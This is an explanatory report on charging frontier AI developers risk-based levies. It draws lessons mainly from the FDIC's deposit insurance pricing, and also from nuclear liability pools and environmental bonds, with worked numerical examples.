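# Charging AI developers according to their risk: lessons from deposit insurance, nuclear liability pools and environmental bonds

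## What a risk-based levy is and why it is proposed for AI

A levy is a compulsory charge on firms under a public scheme, whether the law calls it a premium, an assessment, a contribution or a fee. The rate of a risk-based levy depends on how likely each firm is to cause a loss and how large that loss would be. American banks pay one to insure their depositors. In the past few years, lawyers and policy researchers have proposed similar charges for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. It is not yet clear whether anyone can assess these companies' risk well enough to base a charge on it, and most of the difficulties in designing an AI levy stem from this uncertainty.

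### The basic formula

The charge is a multiplication:

**charge = exposure base × rate**

The exposure base is a measure of the firm's size, such as a bank's liabilities or how much customers use a developer's models. The rate reflects how likely a loss is and how large it would be. The EU's AI Act likewise defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*). Regulators often quote rates in basis points, or hundredths of one per cent, so a rate of 5 basis points on a base of $10 billion comes to $5 million.

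Two hypothetical firms, A and B, each have an exposure base of $10 billion and could each cause a $5 billion loss. They differ only in how likely that loss is. Each firm's expected loss is the probability of the loss multiplied by its size, which gives the average yearly cost over a very long run. The two expected losses total $30 million a year, so a scheme must collect that amount to break even.

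| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a $5 billion loss | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Expected loss per year | $5 million | $25 million |
| Flat charge (15 basis points each) | $15 million | $15 million |
| Scaled charge (5 and 25 basis points) | $5 million | $25 million |

The flat charge is unfair to A, but the bigger problem is that it weakens B's incentive to become safer. Suppose B could cut its yearly chance of a loss to 0.2% by spending $8 million a year. Expected losses would fall by $15 million, so the spending is worthwhile. But the flat charge splits that saving between both firms, so B gets back only $7.5 million and ends up $500,000 worse off. With twenty equal firms in the scheme, B would get back only $750,000. Under the scaled charge, B keeps the whole $15 million.

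This assumes that the assessor knows the probabilities. If the assessor mistakes B for a firm like A, B pays $5 million, less than it would under the flat charge. A levy based on inaccurate scores can therefore be worse than a flat one.

### When a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes

Courts already make firms pay for harm. The main economic argument for adding a levy is that some firms are judgment-proof, meaning they cannot pay all the damages a court may hold them liable for, and the part they cannot pay does not deter them. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed this in a model of accidents. When the law in the model makes injurers pay regardless of fault, they take too little care whenever their assets are less than the harm, and they take less care the poorer they are.

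Suppose a firm worth $100 billion sells a product that has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the firm can lose no more than its $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year, and victims or taxpayers bear the other $900 million. A precaution that costs $200 million a year and halves the chance of disaster would reduce expected harm by $500 million a year. The firm would not buy it, because its own expected loss would fall by only $50 million.

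The firm has even less financial reason to take precautions that limit the damage. If it reduced the harm from a disaster from $1 trillion to $200 billion, it would still go bankrupt, so its owners would gain nothing from avoiding the other $800 billion.

A levy changes the firm's calculation because it is due every year, not only after a disaster. If priced at the full expected harm, it would cost the firm $1 billion a year, or 1% of its worth. The firm could pay that, though it could never pay $1 trillion in damages. Halving the risk would then save it $500 million a year, so the $200 million precaution would be worth taking. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says risk-priced insurance premiums likewise bring expected losses forward and spread them over time.

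A firm with few assets could, however, in principle spend too much on care. It in effect buys care at a discount, because creditors and victims would take the money anyway if the firm went bankrupt. Trout, following Shavell, points out that this effect matters less when harm is less likely. It therefore offers little reassurance about rare disasters.

### Moral hazard, care and activity

Some levies also buy cover, which means that the scheme pays the victims in the firm's place. This creates moral hazard, where a firm takes less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. If a scheme covered the whole trillion dollars for a flat fee, the $100 billion firm would no longer have even its own assets at stake. It would then pay nothing to halve the risk, whereas without cover it would have paid up to $50 million a year.

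Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, describes judgment-proofness, a firm's inability to pay for all the harm it causes, as a form of moral hazard in which the public is the unwilling insurer. That seems right, and it means that the public already bears this risk when there is no scheme. But according to Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, compulsory insurance improves a firm's incentives when the insurer can observe how much care the firm takes, and weakens them when the insurer cannot. In the second case, a minimum asset requirement may work better. Likewise, a public levy that pays for losses improves incentives only if its administrator can observe how much care firms take.

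Economists distinguish between care, which is how cautiously a firm does something, and activity, which is how much of it the firm does. For a driver, activity is the number of miles driven and care is how cautiously they drive each one. An AI developer's activity would include how many powerful models it trains and how widely it releases them. Its care would include testing models before release, protecting them from theft and watching for misuse.

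The distinction matters for liability law. *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* argues that people who must pay for every accident they cause will consider both how careful to be and how much of the activity to do. People who are careful enough to escape blame will ignore the accidents that remain, and will keep increasing the activity until doing more brings them no further benefit. Inability to pay distorts both choices. Shavell (2005) shows that people whose assets fall short of the possible harm also take part in dangerous activities too often. The $100 billion firm would launch its product for a profit of $150 million a year, despite an expected harm of $1 billion, because its own expected loss is only $100 million.

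The two halves of the levy formula correspond roughly to these two choices. The exposure base discourages activity, since a firm that does more pays more, but only the rate can reward care. A uniform tax on AI revenue or usage would somewhat shrink every developer's business without giving any developer a reason to run it more safely. But care is harder to observe than activity, as Trout notes of insurers.

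Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, more pessimistically suggests that spending on safety against rare, extreme losses responds little to the size of the liability, so raising a developer's maximum liability far above $200 billion would probably just reduce activity. The paper does not measure this, but if it is true, a levy on the most extreme risks would do more to reduce activity than to encourage caution.

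### Three precedents, only one of them a risk-based levy

Proposals for AI borrow from other industries, sometimes from several at once. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025), for example, looks for precedents in energy, agriculture, finance and medicine. Of deposit insurance, nuclear liability pools and environmental bonds, only deposit insurance fully bases what firms are charged on the danger they pose.

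In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the public body that repays depositors when a bank fails, builds up a fund in advance. It sets each bank's rate using a formula that combines several measures of the bank's finances and riskiness. The differences can be small; the FDIC's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Assessments Thresholds, Rate Schedules, and Adjustments* (2026) would lower the starting rates by 2 basis points for small banks and by 1 for large ones. If A and B were banks, B would pay the higher rate every year, before anything had gone wrong.

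The American nuclear pool collects most of its money after an accident rather than in advance. Reactor operators buy ordinary insurance to cover the first part of the losses from an accident. If the losses exceed that cover, every operator becomes liable for a further payment, called a retrospective premium. The maximum premium is the same for every large reactor, however well its operator runs it. If A and B were reactor operators, they would face the same maximum even though B is more dangerous.

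Each company's environmental bond is based on the estimated cost of its own clean-up, and the money is not pooled with other companies'. Before a company starts to dig a mine, for example, the regulator requires it to provide money, a bond or a guarantee large enough to restore the site. The company gets this security back if it does the work itself. If it goes bankrupt or walks away, the regulator uses the security to restore the site. This addresses the judgment-proof problem directly, by setting assets aside before they can disappear. However, it works only if someone can estimate the cost in advance and the company can secure that amount, and a company worth $100 billion cannot post a bond for $1 trillion.

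Deposit insurance is the most relevant precedent for pricing risk, the nuclear liability pool for raising more money than one firm has, and the environmental bond for ensuring that a firm meets its own obligations.

### Why writers propose such charges for AI

Friedman gives three reasons why frontier developers spend too little on safety: the possible losses are larger than any firm could pay, competition puts cautious firms at a disadvantage, and regulation lags behind the technology.

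Friedman cites estimates that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion and Hurricane Katrina $125 billion, and argues that an AI system could help someone release a worse virus or attack infrastructure on a larger scale. These figures are comparisons rather than forecasts, but they show that the reach of the judgment-proof problem depends heavily on the size of the loss. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for a single company, and finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with net assets in the hundreds of billions, could pay that themselves. The judgment-proof argument therefore applies mainly to smaller developers for losses of that size, but to all developers for a loss on the scale of the pandemic.

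Private insurance does not currently fill the gap. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, describes insurers pulling back from AI. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, also criticize relying on the courts alone, arguing that they are slow and ill-equipped and that most cases settle without an expert inquiry into what went wrong. These weaknesses matter more now in the United States, where the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that this sets up conflicts over who pays.

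The argument from competition is that a developer that moves staff and computing power from new capabilities to safety may fall behind rivals that do not. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, the chief executive of xAI, who had held back on humanoid robots and then decided that "it's happening whether I do it or not". One executive's remark is weak evidence of how a whole industry behaves. A stronger argument is that rivals can copy a good safety tool once it is released, so its developer bears the cost but captures only part of the benefit. A risk-based levy would offset some of this disadvantage, because a safer firm would pay less whatever its rivals did. The discount would have to be large to compete with the rewards of leading the market, and it would not affect rivals outside the scheme.

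Regulation can lag behind technology. Friedman gives the example of a rule that requires safety audits only for models above a certain size, and so misses smaller models once new designs make them dangerous too. A levy leaves developers free to find the cheapest way of becoming safer, but it can also become outdated.

The formula behind the rate also needs updating. Friedman suggests using computing power, the number of a model's parameters and revenue as inputs, but these reflect a developer's size more than how careful it is.

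### What governments charge AI developers today

As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to charge AI developers according to their assessed risk. The closest equivalent is a section of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026), which requires large frontier developers to pay "pro rata shares" of the state's cost of administering the law. The section takes effect on 1 January 2027, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has already opened. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and has yearly revenue above $500 million (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The section does not tie a company's share to the danger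 it poses, and the total can only cover the regulator's costs, which don't depend on the harm a model might do.

Other American measures vary developers' duties rather than their charges. California and Illinois, like New York, have built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill in Congress, would create what Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) calls a risk-based system, but its requirements rise with the size of the developer. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, revenue, robots and tokens (the small units of text that models process), but none of the 34 is a charge scaled to a developer's assessed risk.

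New York will nonetheless collect some of the information that a risk-based levy would need. Pozza and colleagues note that every three months, large developers must send the state's new AI office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which will also send out the bills, but the law does not connect the bills to the risk summaries.

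## Scoring banks and setting their premiums

The FDIC has scaled American banks' premiums to risk since 1993. It bills every insured bank each quarter, and the bill is the bank's exposure base multiplied by its yearly rate and divided by four, according to the FDIC's *Assessments, Large Bank Pricing*. The FDIC takes the base straight from the bank's accounts and sets the rate with a formula that combines the accounts with examiners' opinions. It uses different formulas for small and large banks.

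### The exposure base

Until 2011 the base was a bank's domestic deposits, so a bank that borrowed in other ways could pay less without being any safer. The base is now the bank's average total assets minus its average tangible equity (roughly the owners' money), so it is close to the total the bank owes. A bank with $50 billion of assets and $5 billion of tangible equity has a base of $45 billion.

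Congress ordered the change in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, partly to make the largest banks pay more. *A History of Risk-Based Premiums at the FDIC* (Garnett, Henry and colleagues, 2020) reports that before the change, banks with more than $10 billion in assets held 80% of the industry's assets but paid 70% of the premiums. Afterwards they paid about 80%. The paper also cites a Bank for International Settlements study which found that American banks, especially large ones, relied less on volatile wholesale funding and more on domestic deposits after the change. Foreign banks' branches in the United States, which the new base did not affect, made no such shift. Other new rules came in during the same years, so the evidence is not conclusive, but it suggests that firms move their business towards whatever the base leaves out.

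### What examiners contribute

Bank supervisors give each bank a set of ratings called CAMELS. Each letter stands for one component:

| Letter | Component | What examiners judge |
|---|---|---|
| C | Capital adequacy | Whether the owners' money could absorb likely losses |
| A | Asset quality | Whether borrowers will repay the bank's loans |
| M | Management | Whether the bank's leaders understand and control its risks |
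| E | Earnings | Whether profits are large and steady enough |
| L | Liquidity | Whether the bank could pay out cash at short notice |
| S | Sensitivity to market risk | How badly a change in interest rates or prices would hurt it |

Examiners rate each component from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest). They also give an overall rating on the same scale, which they decide by judgement rather than by averaging the components. For pricing, the FDIC calculates a weighted average of the component ratings. In the small-bank formula, capital and management count for 25% each, asset quality for 20% and the other three for 10% each.

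The FDIC considered using only published accounts when it designed its first risk-based system. It decided that examiners had more and better information than financial reports could provide, because they were in regular contact with banks. But it did not want to depend on examiners alone, because it thought a weak bank's premium should fall as soon as the bank raised more capital, even if examiners had not yet changed their opinion of it.

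In December 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), the council of American bank regulators, completed its first comprehensive revision of the CAMELS rating system in 30 years. The new version keeps the six components but ties ratings more closely to problems that could materially damage a bank's finances. Each agency must still adopt it. Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026) reports that examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, will use the old version until the agency adopts the new one.

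### The formula for small banks

A small bank, for this purpose, is generally one with less than $10 billion in assets. If the FDIC has insured it for at least five years, its rate depends on its average CAMELS rating and seven financial ratios:

- capital as a share of assets;
- profit before tax as a share of assets;
- loans that borrowers have stopped repaying on time;
- property other than the bank's own premises, which is mostly what it has seized from borrowers;
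- deposits obtained through brokers, above 10% of assets;
- growth in assets over the past year, above 10%;
- a loan mix index.

The loan mix index measures how much of a bank's lending is of a kind that has gone bad in the past. The FDIC multiplies each loan type's share of the bank's assets, such as the share in construction loans or mortgages, by the industry's historical write-off rate for that type, then adds up the results. A bank with a large construction portfolio therefore pays more even when all its borrowers are paying on time.

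The FDIC multiplies each of the eight measures by a fixed number, then adds the results and a constant to get a rate in basis points. The examiners' overall rating limits that rate. Whatever its ratios, a bank rated 1 or 2 pays at most 18 basis points, and one rated 4 or 5 pays at least 18.

Before adjustments, rates for both small and large banks range from 5 to 32 basis points. The FDIC's *Historical Information on Assessment Rates* (2024) shows that this schedule took effect in January 2023, and the Kansas City Fed confirms that it still applied to established community banks in mid-2026. Small banks insured for less than five years pay at least 9 basis points, because new banks have failed more often than established ones.

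### The scorecard for large banks

The FDIC rates large banks with a scorecard, a published formula that combines several measures of a bank into one risk score. A higher score means more risk. One version is for most banks with at least $10 billion in assets. The other is mainly for "highly complex" banks, which have at least $50 billion in assets and belong to groups with at least $500 billion. This version adds measures of trading risk, exposure to single counterparties and short-term borrowing.

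The calculation has four steps.

1. **Performance score.** The FDIC converts each measure to a score from 0 to 100 and takes a weighted average. CAMELS ratings count for 30%, the bank's ability to withstand losses on its assets for 50%, and its ability to withstand a loss of funding for 20%.

2. **Loss severity factor.** The performance score reflects how likely the bank is to get into trouble. This factor reflects how much its failure would cost. As the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix D to Subpart A of Part 327* describes, the FDIC imagines a failure under standard assumptions. Uninsured depositors and other unsecured lenders withdraw money, the bank shrinks to match, and its assets lose value until it has almost no capital left. The FDIC then estimates what the remaining assets would fetch and what it would lose. The result becomes a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, and the FDIC multiplies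 the performance score by it to get the total score.

3. **Discretionary adjustment.** The FDIC may raise or lower the total score by up to 15 points if the scorecard misses something important.

4. **Conversion to a rate.** A total score of 30 or less earns the minimum of 5 basis points, and a score of 90 or more the maximum of 32. Between them the rate follows a curve:

**rate = 5 + 27 × [1.4245 × (score ÷ 100)³ − 0.0385]**

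Because the formula cubes the score, the rate rises slowly at first and then steeply. Raising the score from 30 to 40 adds about 1.4 basis points to the rate, while raising it from 80 to 90 adds more than 8.

A bank with long-term unsecured debt can then have its rate cut by up to 5 basis points or half the rate, whichever is less, because the holders of that debt lose their money before the FDIC does. A large bank that depends heavily on brokered deposits can pay up to 10 basis points more. The final rate can therefore range from 2.5 to 42 basis points.

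### One bank's bill

A hypothetical bank has $50 billion of assets and $5 billion of tangible equity, and its examiners rate every CAMELS component 2. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix B to Subpart A of Part 327* converts an average rating C into a score of 25 + (20/3) × (C² − 1), or 45 for this bank. Each of the other measures scores 0 at one fixed value and 100 at another, and values in between are scored proportionally.

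| Measure | Bank's figure | Scores 0 at | Scores 100 at | Score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average CAMELS rating | 2.0 | (minimum score is 25) | 3.5 | 45.0 | 30% | 13.5 |
| Capital ÷ assets | 10% | 13% | 6% | 42.9 | 5% | 2.1 |
| Higher-risk assets ÷ capital and reserves | 54% | 0% | 135% | 40.0 | 17.5% | 7.0 |
| Core earnings ÷ assets | 1% | 2% | 0% | 50.0 | 10% | 5.0 |
| Troubled loans and other assets ÷ capital and reserves | 35% | 7% | 100% | 30.1 | 17.5% | 5.3 |
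| Core deposits ÷ liabilities | 70% | 87% | 5% | 20.7 | 12% | 2.5 |
| Liquid assets ÷ funding that could leave quickly | 100% | 243% | 7% | 60.6 | 8% | 4.8 |
| **Performance score** | | | | | | **40.2** |

The FDIC calculates two measures of concentration and two of credit quality, and from each pair it uses the one that gives the worse score. The table shows only the measures used for this bank.

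Suppose the estimated loss from a failure equals 12.6% of the bank's domestic deposits. The loss severity factor is then 1, so the total score is also 40.2. The curve turns this into a rate of 6.47 basis points. If no adjustments apply, the bank owes 0.0647% of $45 billion, or about $29.1 million a year.

Now suppose the bank's troubled loans and other troubled assets rise from 35% of capital and reserves to 80%. The score for that measure rises from 30.1 to 78.5, which raises the total score to 48.7. The rate becomes 8.41 basis points and the bill becomes $37.8 million. If examiners then lower every CAMELS component from 2 to 3, the total score rises by another 10 points and the bill reaches $52.9 million. The downgrade adds only slightly more to the score than the bad loans did, but nearly twice as much to the bill, because the rate rises faster at higher scores.

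With the original figures, raising the loss severity factor from 0.8 to 1.2 would also increase the bill from $23.6 million to $37.3 million.

The FDIC could also change the bill at its discretion. In a 2020 case, a bank argued that the scorecard exaggerated the likely losses on its government-backed mortgages. The FDIC took 5 points off the bank's total score, because no other large bank had such a concentration of government-guaranteed loans and the standard loss rates fitted them badly. It rejected the bank's separate objection to classing some of its investments as higher-risk. A 5-point reduction would save the invented bank about $3.7 million a year.

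A bank that disagrees with its risk assignment can ask for a review within 90 days, but must pay its premium in the meantime. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), it cannot use that review to dispute its CAMELS ratings, which it must take up with the regulator that assigned them.

In June 2026 the FDIC proposed lowering rates for both small and large banks and raising the boundary between the two groups from $10 billion to $30 billion of assets. FDIC staff expect the new boundary to move 76 banks into the small category, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). Large banks could also cut their rates by up to 1 basis point by preparing for their own failure, for example by making information available in advance. The FDIC does not appear to have finalized the proposal by early December 2026. The invented bank would remain large, and the general cut of 1 basis point would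 save it $4.5 million a year.

### Where the weights came from

The formula the FDIC has used for small banks since 2016 is based on a statistical model of actual failures. The FDIC had records from the financial crisis of 2008 and its aftermath, when hundreds of small banks failed, and from the banking crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s. It looked for the measures that best predicted whether a bank would fail within three years, kept those that were statistically significant, and used the model to decide how much each should count.

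The FDIC needed so many failures because a few reveal little about what makes banks fail. If 400 out of 8,000 banks fail, chance would typically throw off an estimate of the failure rate by about a twentieth of its value. If only 4 fail, the typical error is about half its value. The FDIC also had to separate the effects of eight measures that often worsen together, which takes far more data than estimating a single rate.

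When the FDIC built its previous model in 2006, too few banks had failed in the preceding years for it to model failures. The model instead predicted a more common event: whether examiners would downgrade a healthy bank to a rating of 3 or worse within a year. A downgrade is a reasonable warning sign, but it is an examiner's opinion, so a model fitted to downgrades can learn what worries examiners but will miss any risks they overlook.

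Large banks were harder to score, because few of them failed even in 2008 and 2009. The FDIC therefore had its own experts rank large banks by how risky they were at the end of 2009. Banks that had failed or received significant government support were treated as the riskiest. The FDIC then chose measures that would have predicted this ranking up to three years earlier. When it checked the same measures against actual failures and rescues, they generally predicted those too.

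So the large-bank scorecard is less precise than it looks. It gives a rate to a hundredth of a basis point, but it was fitted to the judgement of FDIC staff looking back on one crisis. A first AI scorecard would also have to rely on expert rankings, and its experts would have no comparable crisis to look back on, because no AI developer has yet caused a loss on the scale that a levy would be meant to cover.

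### From flat premiums to scaled ones

For almost 60 years every bank paid the same rate for deposit insurance. The FDIC began insuring deposits in 1934 at about 8.3 basis points, and the law did not let it charge risky banks more than safe ones. Many banks failed in the 1980s and drained the insurance fund. Congress ordered a study of risk-based premiums in 1989, and the FDIC recommended them the following year, arguing that they would stop safe banks from subsidizing risky ones and would discourage risk-taking. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act of 1991 made risk-based premiums compulsory.

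The first version, in 1993, was a grid of nine cells. A bank's capital determined its row and its examiners' view determined its column. The rates were in basis points of domestic deposits:

| | Healthy (CAMELS 1 or 2) | Some concern (3) | Substantial concern (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 23 | 26 | 29 |
| Adequately capitalized | 26 | 29 | 30 |
| Less than adequately capitalized | 29 | 30 | 31 |

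The most dangerous banks paid only about a third more than the safest. The FDIC knew this was too little, but it had to rebuild its fund quickly, and most of the money had to come from the safest category because most banks were in it. The FDIC also feared that a very high premium would push a struggling bank into failure. Any scheme that charges firms already in trouble faces the same problem, and safer firms then have to make up the shortfall.

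From 1996 to 2006, the law exempted most banks from paying premiums, so the system barely scaled them to risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Reform Act of 2005, which took effect the next year, let the FDIC charge every bank again. In 2007 the FDIC merged the nine cells into four risk categories, after finding that some cells had similar failure rates and others contained hardly any banks. Rates then ran from 5 to 43 basis points. The FDIC also began to vary rates within the safest category, using separate methods for small and large banks.

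After these reforms, premiums still depended little on how much a failure would cost. In 2009, as failures mounted, the FDIC began adjusting rates for the kinds of debt that would raise or lower its losses. In 2011 it introduced the current exposure base and the large-bank scorecard, which measures the cost of failure directly. Because examiners' ratings and credit ratings had often been slow to reflect trouble at large banks, the FDIC also chose forward-looking measures for the scorecard, so that a bank would pay for a risk when it took it on rather than when the losses arrived.

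### Europe and India

European deposit insurers start from the total they want to raise. A 2014 EU directive requires each national scheme to base a bank's contribution on its covered deposits (generally up to €100,000 per depositor) and on how risky it is. The European Banking Authority's guidelines of 2015 turn this into a formula:

**contribution = contribution rate × covered deposits × risk weight × adjustment coefficient**

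The contribution rate is the same for every bank. The risk weight is based on measures in five categories: capital; liquidity and funding; asset quality; business model and management; and potential losses to the scheme. The guidelines set minimum weights for these categories that added up to 75%, and let national authorities distribute the other 25%. The adjustment coefficient scales all contributions up or down so that their total meets the year's target.

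A bank's bill therefore depends partly on its competitors. If every other bank became safer, the coefficient would rise and a bank whose own risk had not changed would pay more. An American bank's rate depends on its own score until the FDIC changes the schedule. The European range was also narrower. Under the 2015 guidelines, weights could run from 50% for the safest banks to 200% for the riskiest, a ratio of four to one, and many schemes could choose a smaller ratio. American rates run from 5 to 32 basis points, a ratio of more than six to one. Court challenges to European levies have since tested how much of such a calculation the authorities must disclose.

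For more than 60 years from 1962, India's deposit insurer, a subsidiary of the Reserve Bank of India, charged all banks the same rate, most recently 12 paise a year for every 100 rupees of deposits (12 basis points). In October 2025 the Reserve Bank said that this was simple to run but took no account of how sound a bank was. It announced that risk-based premiums would begin in the financial year starting in April 2026, with sounder banks paying less. Discounts from a familiar rate are politically easier to introduce than surcharges and don't risk bankrupting weak banks, but they bring in less money unless the insurer raises the standard rate.

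The International Association of Deposit Insurers set three conditions for risk-based premiums in its 2014 *Core Principles*. All banks should be able to see how the insurer calculates premiums, the categories should differ significantly, and each bank's rating should stay confidential. The FDIC publishes its formulas and a spreadsheet with which banks can estimate their rates, but it keeps CAMELS ratings secret because news of a bad rating could start a run. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a particular bank's premium was calculated correctly.

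## How well bank premiums tracked the danger

The FDIC has tested its risk categories by counting how many banks in each later failed. The categories put banks in roughly the right order, but the premiums differed far less than the risks. Garnett and colleagues give the results for the four categories that the FDIC introduced in 2007, splitting the safest category into quarters from lowest risk to highest.

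| Risk category | Rate in 2007–08 (basis points) | Banks that failed within five years |
|---|---|---|
| I, safest quarter | 5–7 across category I | 0.51% |
| I, second quarter | | 0.83% |
| I, third quarter | | 1.99% |
| I, riskiest quarter | | 4.57% |
| II | 10 | 4.82% |
| III | 28 | 13.09% |
| IV | 43 | 60.60% |

A bank in category IV was about 119 times as likely to fail as one in the safest quarter of category I, but its premium rate was less than nine times as high. Banks in the riskiest quarter of category I failed almost as often as those in category II but paid at most 7 basis points.

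The high failure rate in category IV is also less impressive than it looks, because those banks were short of capital and had the worst ratings, so many were already close to failing. Spotting trouble early is harder. The FDIC measures how well a formula ranks banks by risk with an accuracy ratio, which is 0 if the formula does no better than chance and 1 if it ranks every bank that later fails as riskier than every bank that survives. For small banks at the end of 2006, the method then in use had a ratio of only 0.35 for failures over the next three years. Its ratio was 0.78 at the end of 2008 and 0.94 at the end of 2010, when the crisis was well under way. The formula that replaced it in 2016 would have achieved 0.70 at the end of 2006, but the FDIC built it with data from the same crisis, so some of that improvement comes from hindsight.

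### Ten years of free insurance

From 1996 to 2006, the ranking of banks hardly mattered because nearly all of them paid no premiums. The Deposit Insurance Funds Act of 1996 barred the FDIC from charging well-capitalized, highly rated banks while its fund held at least 1.25% of insured deposits. Garnett and colleagues say more than 95% of banks paid nothing. The FDIC's *Deposit Insurance*, a chapter in the agency's history of the 2008 crisis, gives a lower figure of at least 90% at any one time.

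The law used premiums to fill the fund rather than to price risk, so once the fund was full, healthy banks owed nothing more. The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee, a group of outside experts, defended this approach in *Deposit Insurance Reform Options* (2000), arguing that banks still bore the risk because together they would have to make good any later losses. But a failed bank cannot pay afterwards, so the survivors pay for its losses. Each bank therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful but pays nothing for its own risk-taking.

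New banks did especially well. By 2005 more than 1,100 of them held $262 billion of deposits without ever having paid a premium.

Meanwhile, insured deposits grew faster than the fund, so the fund fell from 1.33% of insured deposits at the end of 1996 to 1.21% at the end of 2006. Congress then let the FDIC charge every bank again, but gave older banks about $4.7 billion in credits for their past payments. The fund therefore stood at only 1.22% at the end of 2007, just before the crisis.

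The FDIC's deposit insurance fund held $52.8 billion in March 2008. By the end of 2009, after 165 bank failures in two years, its balance was minus $20.9 billion. The balance subtracts money set aside for failures that the FDIC expects, so the agency had not run out of cash, but it had to raise a great deal quickly. It increased every bank's rate by 7 basis points, imposed a special charge of $5.5 billion and made banks pay $45.7 billion of future premiums early. Banks had paid almost nothing in good years, with premiums of $32 million in 2006, but they paid $17.7 billion in 2009, during a recession (Oosthuizen and Zalla, 2022, *Funding deposit insurance*).

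The fund's target was too low for the size of the crisis, so the fund would have run out whatever banks had paid during the free decade. Even if it had reached 1.5% of insured deposits by the end of 2006, the most that the new law allowed, it would have held only about $12 billion more, and its balance fell by nearly $74 billion. The free years probably did more harm to incentives, since a healthy bank could take more risk for a decade without paying any more.

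Bloomberg Government's *FDIC’s Hill Plans Cuts to Bank Deposit Insurance Fund Fees* reports that the fund now holds 1.43% of insured deposits, which the FDIC's chairman, Travis Hill, called the highest level in decades. The rate cuts that the FDIC proposed in June 2026 would slow the fund's progress towards a long-term target of 2%, but every bank would still pay something.

### What a fair premium would be

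In *An Analytic Derivation of the Cost of Deposit Insurance and Loan Guarantees* (1977), the economist Robert Merton priced deposit insurance as a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price even if it is worth less by then. Similarly, if an insured bank's assets fall below what it owes depositors, its owners can leave the assets to the insurer, which pays the depositors in full. The insurer loses the difference, so the fair premium is the value of the option.

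Suppose a bank owes depositors $95 million and has assets of $100 million. A year later the assets are equally likely to have risen or fallen by a fixed amount, and interest is zero. The owners can choose between a cautious strategy and a risky one:

| | Cautious | Risky |
|---|---|---|
| Assets after a year | $110 million or $90 million | $130 million or $70 million |
| Owners keep | $15 million or nothing | $35 million or nothing |
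| Insurer pays | nothing or $5 million | nothing or $25 million |
| Fair premium | $2.5 million | $12.5 million |

The assets are worth $100 million on average under either strategy, but the risky one raises the owners' average return from $7.5 million to $17.5 million. The extra $10 million comes entirely from the insurer. The owners would keep it under a flat premium, but a fair premium would take it back.

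Real premiums are much smaller because a bank's assets rarely move that far in a year. In Merton's full formula, the premium depends on the ratio of deposits to assets, the time until the insurer next checks the bank, and the volatility of the assets (roughly how far their value tends to move). For the same bank, with a check after one year, the fair premium is about 5.5 basis points if volatility is 3% and about 67 if it is 6%. An insurer that mistook one volatility for the other would misprice the premium by a factor of about twelve, and volatility is hard to measure because most bank loans have no market price.

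A bank usually knows more about its loans than the insurer does. Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor (1992) asked in *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?* whether an insurer could overcome this disadvantage by offering banks a choice of terms. A bank that held more capital would pay a lower rate, and the insurer would hope that only safe banks chose that option.

They found that no such menu works if banks compete freely and receive no subsidy through their deposits. A risky bank that poses as safe gets its insurance below cost, so the insurer must make posing as safe expensive. If deposits earned banks a special profit, replacing some deposits with capital would mean giving up that profit, and the insurer could use this to separate safe banks from risky ones. But banks in a competitive market earn no such profit. They allow one exception, where the insurer is less averse to risk than anyone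 else in the economy.

Freixas and Rochet replied in 1998 with *Fair Pricing of Deposit Insurance. Is It Possible? Yes. Is It Desirable? No.* They showed that fair pricing is feasible under more general assumptions, but argued that it is not generally the best policy for society. In practice, an insurer also need not rely on what banks choose to reveal. Examiners can read loan files and question managers, which reduces banks' information advantage but does not remove it. An AI levy would face the same problem, because a developer knows more about its unreleased models than an outside assessor does.

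### Estimates of mispricing and its effects

*Deposit Insurance is Not Fair*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, compares the FDIC's past rates with an estimate of the fairest rates it could have charged. On average, the actual rates differed from the fair ones by more than 3 basis points. That is a large error, more than two-fifths of the average rate, which was below 7 basis points. But any estimate of a fair rate depends heavily on how often one expects a banking crisis, and the United States has had only a few.

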